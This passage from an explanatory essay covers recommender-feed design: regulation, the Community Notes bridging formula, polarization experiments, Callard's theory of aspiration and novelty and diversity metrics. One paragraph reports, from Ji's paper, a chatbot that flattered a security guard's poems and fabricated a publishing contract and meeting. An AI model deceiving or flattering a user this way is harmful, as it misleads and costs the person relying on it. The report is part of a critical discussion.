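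Labelling errors also do more harm under strict rules. If an interview with an actor who has taken up astronomy is mislabelled as gossip, a feed that gives gossip a lower weight might still show it, whereas a ban could hide it for months. Trattner suggests that the interface should show how the system has interpreted a request and let people correct that interpretation. He also proposes checking over time whether an excluded topic comes back early, and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. Regulators could run both checks without deciding whether the control improves anyone's life.

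### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let people switch between them directly. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which is automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Trattner notes that neither article gives people a general right to a full reset.

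A platform can satisfy Article 38 with a feed that puts the newest posts first. That feed would ignore both Ines's taste for gossip and her interest in astronomy. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closer to what she needs. They recommend complete and permanent resets, and feedback controls with swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when it assesses whether platforms comply with the Digital Services Act. The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which may cover unfair personalisation.

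In the United States, lawmakers have concentrated on minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents, and the technology industry has challenged the California law in court. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a 2019 Senate bill that Congress did not pass, would have required large platforms to offer everyone a feed that uses only the data people expressly provide for that purpose. Such a feed could have used Ines's written request but not the record of her evenings of gossip.

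## Ranking by agreement across divided groups

A feed ranked by what each person says they want may show them less from their political opponents, as happened in Milli and colleagues' simulated re-ranking of Twitter. Bridging-based ranking instead favours items liked by people who usually disagree with each other.

### Diverse approval

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, so that people have room to argue productively, deliberate or cooperate. They don't want to end conflict or pull everyone towards the centre. They also don't recommend simply showing people more posts from the other side, since some research suggests this can make relations worse.

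A platform can't observe trust, so it needs to rank posts using a signal that it can predict for each one. It could occasionally ask users how warmly they feel towards each party and compare their answers with the posts they had just seen. It could also train a model to detect contempt, or look for what Ovadya and Thorburn call diverse approval, where people approve of an item although they would normally disagree with its creator.

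Diverse approval differs from majority approval. If 80 percent of a platform's users lean left, a post can win a large majority without a single conservative liking it. Approval also doesn't require agreement. A conservative might approve of a liberal's fair summary of a tax plan and still oppose the plan.

The system also has to identify who usually disagrees with whom. Polis, a public consultation tool that Taiwan has used, infers this from votes. Participants agree, disagree or pass on short statements, and the software sorts the participants into two to five groups by voting pattern. It then highlights the statements with the most agreement across all the groups.

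Some evidence links diverse approval to quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be much better than those with a politically uniform one, for example in containing more helpful and respectful language. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that promoting such comments would change how people feel about each other.

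### The Community Notes formula

The best-known bridging algorithm selects fact-checking notes. Twitter (now X) began testing it in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, described it in *Birdwatch* (2022), and later renamed the feature Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes on posts that might mislead people, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). X shows a note to everyone if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful.

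To decide this, the algorithm fits a formula to all the ratings:

Predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the global mean, which reflects how generous ratings are in general. The rater intercept iᵤ is high for someone who tends to call everything helpful. The rater factor fᵤ and the note factor fₙ place each on a scale of viewpoints. If the rater and note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive and raises the predicted rating. If they are on opposite sides, it lowers the rating. The note intercept iₙ captures the approval that neither the rater's generosity nor a shared viewpoint can explain. X publishes a note when this intercept is high enough.

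The algorithm finds the values that best reproduce the known ratings, without any data on who is on the left or the right. People who rate notes similarly therefore end up with similar factors. According to *Community Notes by X*, an online explanation of the algorithm, the resulting scale roughly matches left and right.

Suppose 80 left-leaning raters have a factor of −1 and 20 right-leaning raters have a factor of +1. The global mean is 0.3, every rater's intercept is zero, and a note needs an intercept of 0.4 to appear. Everyone on the left rates note A "helpful" and everyone on the right rates it "not helpful". Half of each side rates note B "helpful" and the other half rates it "somewhat helpful".

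| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating on the left | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Average rating on the right | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Note factor | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Note intercept** | **0.20** | **0.45** |

Note A has the higher average rating, but only note B passes the threshold, because the formula attributes most of note A's support to viewpoint. The predicted rating of note A is 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for a rater on the left and 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for a rater on the right. Both predictions match the actual ratings.

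In this example, the intercept is the midpoint between the two sides' averages, minus the global mean. Another thousand enthusiastic raters on the left would therefore not raise note A's intercept if the global mean stayed the same. In practice, most people rate only a small fraction of notes, raters fall all along the scale, and the algorithm has to estimate all the values at once.

Cunningham and colleagues report that, in Twitter's own research, notes chosen this way were rated more helpful and were better at correcting false information. Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, describes a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. But agreement between left and right is an imperfect sign of accuracy, since the formula can reject a true note that one side strongly dislikes or accept a mistake that both sides share.

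It also chooses notes, not the posts in a feed. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reports that in June 2025 X began asking some contributors to rate ordinary posts that were starting to collect likes, including on whether a post was funny or helped to unify opinion. The company wanted to develop an open-source algorithm for finding posts that people with different perspectives like. According to Social Media Today, X said at the time that the ratings would not affect how many people saw a post, but might later.

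### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues ran the largest independent test of bridging in real feeds, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). They held a contest for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. They then tested all five on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election.

A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, sent the posts to the researchers' server and displayed the altered feed. The sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, including a control group of 2,729 whose feeds were not altered. The main outcome was affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. The researchers measured it by asking people to rate each party's voters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and to say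 how comfortable they were having friends from each party.

With all five algorithms combined, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between the two warmth ratings, which averaged about 40 degrees, shrank by 1.5. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. The drop in the whole index is statistically significant, but the 1.5-degree change alone narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold.

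About half of the reduction in the polarization score came from people feeling cooler towards their own party rather than warmer towards the other. That cooling isn't what Ovadya and Thorburn mean by trust across divides. But people also became more likely to say that most people can be trusted, by 1.7 points out of 100. The algorithms had no detectable effect on empathy with the other party, support for political violence or news knowledge. Well-being didn't change either, as is usual in tests of ranking.

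Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They used each site for only a few minutes a day on their computers, so these changes amount to roughly 7 percent less time on Facebook, 11 percent less on Reddit and 11 percent more on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why the platforms differ. The increase on X suggests that X's own ranking was not keeping people on the site as long as it could have.

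Reported experience got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The measure of experience combines questions about whether people had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they thought was bad for the world.

The five algorithms worked in quite different ways. In this table, bold figures are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

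| Algorithm | What it does | Polarization (SD) | Time on X (minutes a day) | Experience (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | +0.15 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same and lowers insults and outrage | **−0.042** | **+0.48** | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | **+0.36** | **−0.064** |
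| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones predicted to interest both parties | −0.011 | **−0.51** | −0.010 |
| Add News | Inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied leanings | **−0.044** | +0.19 | **−0.068** |

Diverse Approval is the closest to the idea behind Community Notes, and it had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. A language model scored each political post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find it, then did the same for an average Democrat. A post had to score at least 3 with both, and its bridging score was the lower of the two. A post with scores of 5 and 2 was therefore excluded, despite having a higher average than an eligible post with two 3s.

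This result is disappointing but not decisive. The margin of error runs from a reduction of about 0.046 standard deviations to an increase of about 0.024, so the algorithm could work as well as the best of the others or have no effect. The scores were also a language model's guesses about what average party members like, and the researchers did not systematically check them against real people. A fair test of diverse approval in a feed would need actual ratings, which Community Notes uses.

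The team expects larger effects if a platform adopted such algorithms, partly because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarized users might also share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists might change their style to suit the new ranking. This is plausible, and Facebook's 2018 overhaul shows that political parties do adapt to ranking. But they might also learn to game it, and an experiment that alters a few thousand people's feeds can't measure either response. Some of the team are now building open-source recommenders for Bluesky and related apps, which may provide an answer.

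### Less hostility or more agreement?

Feeds can also become less polarizing if they show less hostility. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested this with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as polarizing if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

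After three days of normal feeds, the extension spent a week pushing these posts far down some participants' feeds and adding more of them to others'. Each group had its own control group. People who saw fewer of the posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees cooler. The effect appeared in both directions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the margins of error are wide (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first result). People who saw fewer of these posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but they did not report this difference in the survey after the experiment.

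Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.11 found by Piccardi and colleagues, but the two figures measure different things. The 1.5 is a change in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, and part of it comes from cooler feelings towards their own side. Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other side. Their participants also had more exposure to the intervention, because they agreed to use X daily on a computer and had to have enough politics in their feeds. Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant change in engagement, but a small change could easily go undetected in a one-week study of this size.

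William Brady and colleagues tried a different approach on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest first, and the third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users.

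After the election, the engagement feed contained nearly 80 percent more moral outrage than the newest-first feed. People using the engagement feed saw their networks as more hostile to the other party and were worse at judging what people in those networks considered acceptable. The diversified feed had less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. But the diversified feed did not significantly change how much animosity people perceived, according to a summary of the resulting paper in *Nature*, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*.

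Northwestern University's descriptions of the diversified feed differ. Its news office says the feed ranked very frequent posters lower and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), published by its business school's Kellogg Insight, says the feed only reduced the prominence of accounts that engagement ranking amplifies and made no judgment about content. The drop in toxicity would be a more interesting finding if the second description is right, because a feed that demotes toxic posts will show fewer of them by design.

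Of these feeds, only Diverse Approval ranked posts by whether both sides would like them. Piccardi and colleagues demoted hostile posts, Brady's team limited extreme users, and the two most effective algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge demoted outrage or added news. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a feed can slightly reduce political hostility, but little evidence that it should do so by ranking posts by agreement.

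Demoting hostile posts did not significantly worsen users' experience in any of these tests. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which inserted political posts from accounts people didn't follow, made it worse. Diverse Approval also inserted posts and left reported experience about the same, but people spent about a sixth less time on X.

### A shared aim and a personal one

Bridging is meant to improve relations between groups, regardless of what any one person hopes to become. The Diverse Approval algorithm drew its replacement posts from a single pool for all users. If Ines had been in the group using it, she would have received the same balanced posts about school funding as everyone else, and no more posts about astronomy than before.

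Ines might still endorse such a feed on reflection. Everyone benefits when other people are less hostile, even if each person would rather read something more provocative. She could support bridging as a rule for the whole platform even if it made her own feed a little duller, much as people vote for speed limits they find annoying. That would be a reflective preference about the kind of society she wants to live in. But a platform can't assume she has this preference, and neither her clicks nor her request for astronomy would reveal it.

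People also disagree about whether the shared aim is always good. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that left and right can share a prejudice against a minority, which would count as diverse approval. Some critics argue that destructive conflict can drive social change, and that some groups don't deserve bridging. The measures can also conflict, as in a study Ovadya and Thorburn cite where one intervention reduced dislike between parties but increased support for political violence.

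Ranking by agreement can also favour bland content. Almost nobody objects to puppy videos, so a platform that promoted posts that different groups approve of might fill up with them without improving political discussion. Suppose a puppy video would score 4 with both parties, while a farmer's essay about losing subsidies would score 5 with one party and 3 with the other. A rule that ranks each post by its lower score would place the video above the essay, even though the essay might do more for mutual understanding.

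Designers can limit this by narrowing what people judge. Diverse Approval accepted only posts about political or social issues, which excludes posts about cats. Community Notes asks raters whether a note is helpful on a particular post, so a charming but irrelevant note should fail. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a research review, suggests that the right measure depends on the platform's purpose, and recommends promoting content popular on both sides specifically for political discussion.

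### Pursuits that people with different tastes value

The Community Notes formula belongs to a family of methods that recommenders have long used to predict which films or songs people will like, and nothing in it is political. A platform could apply it to hobbies, books or lessons instead of notes, and the scale would then reflect differences in taste. Ovadya and Thorburn illustrate their framework with the share of people who like the Beatles, Adele and Nickelback.

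Suppose the scale runs from celebrity gossip at −1 to science at +1, and Ines's viewing puts her at −1. The global mean is 0.3, her rater intercept is zero, and two astronomy videos each have a factor of +0.3. The first, a lecture on orbital mechanics, has an intercept of 0.2, so her predicted rating is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.2. The second, a film about a grandmother who shows her neighbors the moons of Jupiter, has an intercept of 0.45, so her predicted rating is 0.3 + 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.45. Both videos are equally about astronomy, but the film appeals to more people who don't usually watch science.

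An ordinary recommender would still rank gossip higher, because a gossip clip with a factor of −0.5 and an intercept of 0.2 has a predicted rating of 1 for Ines. But if she has already asked for astronomy, the platform could use a high intercept to help choose where she should start. That seems the most promising use of bridging for aspiration, although none of these experiments tested it.

The formula is less suited to deciding which pursuits are worthwhile. When left and right both call a note helpful, their agreement is informative because their biases would otherwise lead them to disagree. Differences in taste aren't biases in this sense. Someone bored by fishing isn't mistaken about it, and his boredom is no reason to think less of an angler's lifelong love of the sport. Ovadya and Thorburn list as an open problem how to tell harmful political divides from benign ones, such as the one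 between librarians and people who like fishing.

The rule for combining groups can also rank low the things that a few people love most. In the earlier streaming service example, 80 users valued a popular drama at 2 and a telescope documentary at 0.5, while the other 20 valued them at 1.2 and 5. If the platform takes the lower of the two groups' values, the drama wins by 1.2 to 0.5. If it takes the midpoint, as in the simplified Community Notes example, the documentary wins by 2.75 to 1.6. The midpoint can favor the documentary only because this scale lets the 20 users show how much they love it. On X's scale, where the top answer is "helpful", a note that changed someone's life would get the same score of 1 as a merely useful one.

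The platform would also need ratings from people who are typical of their group. People who dislike the idea of astronomy will rarely try it, and the few who do are probably more open to it than the rest. Their ratings would make astronomy look more widely appealing than it is. Inviting a random sample of people to try each pursuit would reduce the problem, but a fair trial of astronomy takes many evenings, whereas a contributor can rate a note in a minute.

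## Aspiration: coming to value something new

The methods described so far serve values that people already hold. A survey or a written request helps Ines only if she can say what she wants, and a record of her clicks helps only if her behaviour shows it. But she may sense that something in astronomy is worth caring about without being able to say what it is. Agnes Callard's account of aspiration concerns people in this position. In a 2018 interview for Conversations with Tyler, *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything (Ep. 38)*, Callard agrees that they face a version of a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*. The puzzle is that people don't need to look for what they already know, but can't tell where to start looking for what they don't know.

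### The music student

Callard's best-known example is a student who takes a music class to learn to love music. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls her Jane and compares her with a classmate, Brad. Both want a good grade, but Brad would happily get one without learning why music matters, while Jane would refuse any shortcut that left her no closer to loving it. But for now she has to promise herself chocolate to keep listening. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, writes that such a student may also pinch herself to stay awake, or arrange to meet a friend at the symphony so that she can't back out and see a film.

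Jane's reason for listening is hard to state. If she says that music is valuable in itself, she claims more love of music than she has. If she says that she wants the grade, she gives Brad's reason. If she gives both reasons, she describes someone who already loves music and would have little need for a music appreciation class. According to Callard, her present desire for music doesn't explain it either. A weak desire to hear music is a reason to hear some music, but not to make the desire stronger.

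Callard concludes that Jane acts on a special kind of reason, which she calls proleptic, or anticipatory. This single reason has two faces. The proximate face appeals to Jane as she is now, who likes chocolate and good grades. The distal face is the value of music as Jane will see it if she succeeds. Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, adds that someone acting on such a reason knows her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it.

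### How a new value can be one's own

The philosopher Galen Strawson posed a dilemma that seems to make aspiration impossible. Suppose Ines comes to love astronomy. If that love follows from values she already had, she has only worked out their consequences. If it doesn't, it came to her by luck or through someone else's influence, so she can't take credit for it.

Callard answers that in aspiration the later self sets the standard and the earlier self tries to meet it, whereas in a promise the earlier self binds the later one. Ines, fumbling with her binoculars, is doing badly what she will later do well, and she will fully understand what counted as progress only then. Her half-formed interest causes her efforts, and her later understanding is the standard for judging them, so the future doesn't have to cause the past.

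Callard also describes someone who ends up in Osaka by chance and eats extraordinarily well there. Luck explains his first interest in food, but not the work that turns it into a passion. The passion probably didn't follow from a value he already held. He had an inkling of something good and worked to understand it.

Many efforts at self-improvement don't count as aspiration in this sense. Someone who joins a gym to protect her health is serving a value she already has. Callard discusses an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since his teens and left Wall Street for clown school. He needed courage, but he had little to learn about what he wanted. She also separates aspiration from ambition. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (Wolfson, 2024) quotes her as saying that an ambitious person may need help to achieve a goal, while an aspirant needs help to grasp what the goal is.

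Ines is a mixed case. If she wants to know the night sky only so that she can show it to her daughter, she is learning astronomy out of a love she already has, and a platform could help by taking her request literally. She is an aspirant if she also suspects that the sky itself has a value for her that she can't yet describe. Many people who take up a hobby probably have both motives.

### Gradual work or a single leap

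L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience addresses a similar problem but focuses on the moment of decision. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, imagines Dracula offering to make you a vampire. Friends who have accepted are delighted, but they say you can't understand it until you've done it. The change would be epistemically transformative, because only the experience can teach you what it is like, and personally transformative, because it would change what you care about. Paul thinks that having a first child is often like this. Prospective parents can't choose by comparing what their lives would be like with and without a child, because they can't know what life with one would be like. Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, reports Paul's solution that such a choice can be rational if the person values discovering what the new life is like, whether it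 turns out good or bad.

The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, presents the book as an attack on the assumption that people come to value something new through a simple decision to change. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, describes how people considering parenthood spend time with children, imagine family life and try to learn what it involves, in fits and starts. They may decide to go ahead at a particular moment, but that moment comes in the middle of a longer change.

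Some of Paul's other critics argue that people can know a good deal in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman points to people who have cared for a much younger sibling, and others argue that someone who has eaten green and red grapes can reasonably guess what a yellow one tastes like. The entry also describes love as a transformation made of small steps. Having coffee or a first dinner with someone changes little, but after decades a person may find that her life has changed in ways she couldn't have imagined.

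Astronomy is much more like love than like vampirism, because Ines can spend one evening outside with binoculars and then stop. A recommender can therefore suggest small steps one at a time, each of which she can turn down, without having to predict whether astronomy will transform her.

### Is a new kind of reason needed?

Katsafanas doubts that Jane's case is much of a puzzle and gives running as a counterexample. Katsafanas used to hate running but liked being outside, clearing the mind and facing a challenge, and deliberately set out to enjoy the running itself, with success. Running became easier, which removed a reason against it, and it brought new pleasures, such as a sense of control over fatigue. Katsafanas had ordinary reasons to go for a run at every stage, and the balance between them changed.

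People also combine reasons in other cases that don't require a special theory. A skilled athlete, for example, wants both to win and to face real opposition, so he wouldn't be satisfied by beating children or by making the game harder with rocks in his socks. Katsafanas also thinks it is not unusual for people to understand their goals incompletely, since people who argue with a friend often don't know all their motives.

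Callard's partial reply is that if each evening of listening has its own small reason, such as the chocolate, then Jane's eventual love of music looks like a by-product that she never aimed at. This is a fair objection to explaining the evenings one at a time, but it doesn't apply to the example of the runner, who aimed at the change from the start and could say why.

Wolfson thinks Callard makes the student stranger than she needs to be. A more recognisable student has heard a piece that moved her, or has noticed that her friends get more from music than she does. She takes the class to find out what she is missing, and she can explain that reason to others. People who order liver and onions for the first time don't know how it will taste either, and nobody finds that paradoxical. Wolfson suspects that Callard's student, who needs bribes and takes almost no pleasure in music, is less interested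 in music than in her own failure to appreciate it.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument. "I want to find out what they hear in it" is an ordinary reason that can motivate a student through a whole music course, and it still leaves the student to discover the value of music. But the critics agree with Callard that people pursue things whose value they only partly grasp, and a recommender has to account for that whichever theory of reasons is right.

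The dispute affects what a platform should do when Ines's enthusiasm fades. If she is like Callard's student, a badge for ten evenings of observing may keep her going. If she is like Wolfson's, it would be better to remind her of whatever first caught her interest, perhaps by showing her that video again. A badge could also turn a Jane into a Brad. One way to check is to ask whether Ines would be content to earn the badge by leaving astronomy videos running in an empty room.

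Thomason is more sympathetic to Callard but wonders how many changes in people's values fit the theory. She imagines exercising early because no other time is free, then waking early on other days too, and eventually realising that she has become a morning person without ever setting out to. A feed could turn Ines into a fan of astronomy in the same way. She might be glad of it, but she would not have aspired to it.

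Thomason also questions Callard's view that people can aspire only to something good, which implies that a would-be gangster is merely ambitious, not aspiring. Her counterexample is the band Motörhead, whose singer wanted it to be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. The musicians could work hard at that, although outsiders might struggle to say what is good about it. If a platform supported only the aspirations its designers could see value in, it would probably miss some real ones.

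### What a recommender could supply

Callard's description of what helps aspirants suggests several things a recommender could do, though she wasn't writing about feeds. The most obvious is to give people a first glimpse of something they could come to value. Wolfson stresses that the impetus has to come from outside, because people can't simply decide to be moved by something. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (Fazelpour and Magnani, 2025) uses the term "aspirational affordance" for the way shared images, stories and concepts make some possible lives easier to imagine than others. If Ines sees a film about a grandmother who shows her neighbours the moons of Jupiter, she may start to think of astronomy as something a person like her could do.

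Fazelpour and Magnani borrow the idea of affordances from psychology. In the standard example, a flight of stairs offers a way up only to people who can climb it. This is a good reason to order material by difficulty, since a lecture on orbital mechanics has little to offer someone who can't yet find Jupiter. Callard makes a related point that the pleasure of food may lie in fine distinctions a beginner can't taste. Wolfson wants a teacher to provide steps of increasing comprehension, and Callard compares the aspirant to a child learning to ride a bike, who leans on the helper less and less. If a recommender did this well, Ines would need it less each year, which would be a problem for a company that measures its success by visits.

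Aspirants also need examples of people who are further along, because they can't yet judge their own progress. A recommender that learns from millions of people could find Ines somebody who was at her stage two years ago, and that person may help her more than a famous astronomer would. But it can do this only if others have already come to value the same thing. Katsafanas observes that all of Callard's aspirants have models to learn from, and that she doesn't consider anyone who tries to value something nobody else values.

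Company is harder to supply through a screen. Callard's aspirants find fellow travellers to commiserate and compete with, and the friend waiting at the symphony works because Jane would be letting somebody down. A video can't wait for Ines, but a recommender could tell her about an astronomy club that meets nearby. The choice of company matters, since friends can also lead an aspirant astray, as Callard says in Miller's Book Review's *Philosophy Not Working for You?*

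Aspirants also need protection from distraction. Callard lists television, video games and internet surfing among the temptations that offer a quicker reward, and adds that aspirants often have to resist messages that a kind of value is "not for you". An ordinary feed can cause both problems. It puts gossip beside the astronomy, and it may show Ines less astronomy whenever she skips some. Beginners skip a lot, so astronomy could disappear from her feed while she still needs time to come to value it. This is another reason to back her request with a firm limit on gossip and a minimum share of astronomy.

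However, a recommender can't value astronomy for Ines. Callard contrasts the aspirant with a medical patient, who knows that she wants a cure and can leave the medical knowledge to her doctor. Ines can't leave the appreciation of astronomy to an expert. The Compass extension could play and like astronomy videos in a background tab all night, but that would only change her feed, not what she values. Concluding that she ought to love the night sky won't make her feel anything when she looks at it, either. She has to keep going outside to look, even after she fails to find Jupiter.

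### Feeling that one has chosen too early

Too much help can also cut this work short. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) builds on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between three ways of entering a new life. A person who opts recognizes a large, hard-to-reverse choice as her own. A person who converts is pushed into the new life, and a person who drifts enters it by small steps without noticing that she is committing herself. Ji argues that AI systems can make conversion and drift feel like opting. Through what Ji calls algorithmic compression, they turn a vague attraction into a clear plan that seems self-chosen, before the person has had time to learn what it involves or what she is giving up.

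Ji opens with a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, offered him a contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and named a place where he could meet an agent to sign it. The chatbot had made up the contract and the meeting. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took them by train to the company's office in Hangzhou. Ji also gives a more ordinary case, a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make it valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree used to lead to.

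Neither case is strong evidence of compression. False promises harmed the poet and would have done so at any speed, and students misjudged the job market long before AI. Ji's paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't measure how often people settle on a future too soon. Ji also accepts that teachers, families and markets have always shaped what people aspire to, so the case against AI depends on AI making that process faster and more closed.

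That worry is still plausible if Callard is right that people learn what a value is by acting on it. Suppose Ines watches three astronomy videos in a week. The platform adds "amateur astronomer" to her list of interests, fills her feed with telescope reviews and offers her a two-year plan. She may feel that she has found her passion, though she has not yet gone outside to observe the sky. The plan can draw only on her beginner's idea of astronomy. She might have come to love the sky by drawing it, or through the history of navigation, but the feed no longer shows her either. Other people are also less likely to notice because, as Fazelpour and Magnani point out, people can discuss an advertisement or a television programme together, whereas personalised AI output usually reaches one person in private.

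Ji proposes that systems should disclose what they can't predict about a person's future, take account of how much other guidance she has, and help her return to alternatives if a path fails. For a hobby, a system could simply mark an interest as tentative and make it easy to drop. The stakes are lower than for a degree, because Ines can sell the telescope. A feed could keep alternatives open while still protecting her from distraction, by holding back the gossip and offering several routes into astronomy, along with one or two of her other half-formed interests.

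### Measuring a value that is still forming

A platform needs scores to rank items for an aspirant, and the two usual sources of scores both describe her as she is today. The numbers below are invented. The ideal ratings are out of 100, and the last column shows what Ines would say in two years if she kept going.

| Video | Minutes watched today | Ideal rating today | Ideal rating in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
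| An actor's divorce | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Space photographs set to music | 3 | 90 | 45 |
| How to sketch a faint galaxy at the telescope | 0.5 | 30 | 85 |

Ranking by watch time puts the divorce first, and ranking by today's ideals puts the photographs first. The sketching video comes first only in the last column, and the platform doesn't have that data. It couldn't get the data by asking Ines more carefully, because she doesn't yet know what there is to enjoy in an hour of sketching a grey smudge. Callard holds that nobody can identify an aspirant's target from her present beliefs and desires without interpreting them in light of what comes later.

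Today's signals are still useful. If Wolfson is right that aspirants have a real but partial grasp of what they are after, then Ines's high rating for the photographs is good evidence that she should see more of the sky, though poor evidence of which videos will eventually matter to her. Her behaviour is harder to interpret, because if she gives up on the sketching video after 30 seconds, she may be bored by astronomy or struggling with it as Jane struggles with a symphony.

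Ines may not know which it is. Thomason argues that trying to like something and pretending to like it are hard to tell apart, both for the person and for her friends. Someone at a yoga class may be unsure whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so, especially if she thinks she ought to enjoy yoga, and a survey would record the same answer in both cases.

A platform could try to estimate the last column from people who started out like Ines and kept going. The philosopher Sarah Moss has identified a difficulty with this kind of inference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with childbirth. Suppose half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who can't rule out that she will decline one doesn't know that her own chance is a half. Similarly, half of persistent beginners might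 come to love observing, while hardly any of those who hate the cold do. The platform has no record of how Ines feels about standing in a dark field in January, and she may not know herself if she has never done it.

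## Novelty, diversity and serendipity as ranking objectives

A platform can't learn how Ines responds to astronomy without showing her some, and a ranking based on her past behaviour will seldom do that. Researchers have therefore tried adding terms for novelty, diversity and serendipity to the ranking. These terms can get an astronomy video onto her screen, but there is much less evidence on whether she would still care about astronomy months later, because most experiments measure what people consume while the system is still recommending unfamiliar items.

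### Three measures and a short list

Researchers usually calculate an item's novelty from its popularity. If p is the share of users who have already seen the item:

Novelty = −log₂(p)

A video seen by half of all users has a novelty of 1, and each further halving of the audience adds 1. A video seen by one user in a million has a novelty of about 20.

Diversity is a property of a whole list. The system works out a distance between every two items, from 0 for duplicates to 1 for items with nothing in common, and takes the average:

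Diversity = sum of the distances between all pairs ÷ number of pairs

A serendipitous item has to be both unexpected and valued, so a common formula multiplies the two:

Serendipity = unexpectedness × relevance

Unexpectedness can be the item's distance from what the person usually watches, and relevance the predicted chance that she will like it.

Suppose Ines's screen has room for three videos and the platform has five candidates, with these invented values:

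| Video | Relevance | Share who have seen it | Novelty | Unexpectedness | Serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An actor's divorce | 0.9 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| The actor's new partner | 0.8 | 1/8 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| A tour of a singer's house | 0.7 | 1/8 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Jupiter's moons through binoculars | 0.5 | 1/64 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| A lecture on medieval tax law | 0.1 | 1/1024 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

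The two videos about the actor are 0.1 apart, each of them is 0.5 from the house tour, and all other pairs are 0.9 apart. Ranking by relevance alone gives Ines three pieces of gossip. The platform could instead pick the three videos with the highest combined score:

List score = average relevance + 0.5 × diversity + w × average novelty

| List | Relevance | Diversity | Novelty | Score if w = 0.02 | Score if w = 0.08 |
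|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce, new partner, house tour | 0.80 | 0.37 | 2.67 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Divorce, house tour, Jupiter | 0.70 | 0.77 | 3.67 | **1.16** | 1.38 |
| Divorce, Jupiter, tax law | 0.50 | 0.90 | 6.00 | 1.07 | **1.43** |

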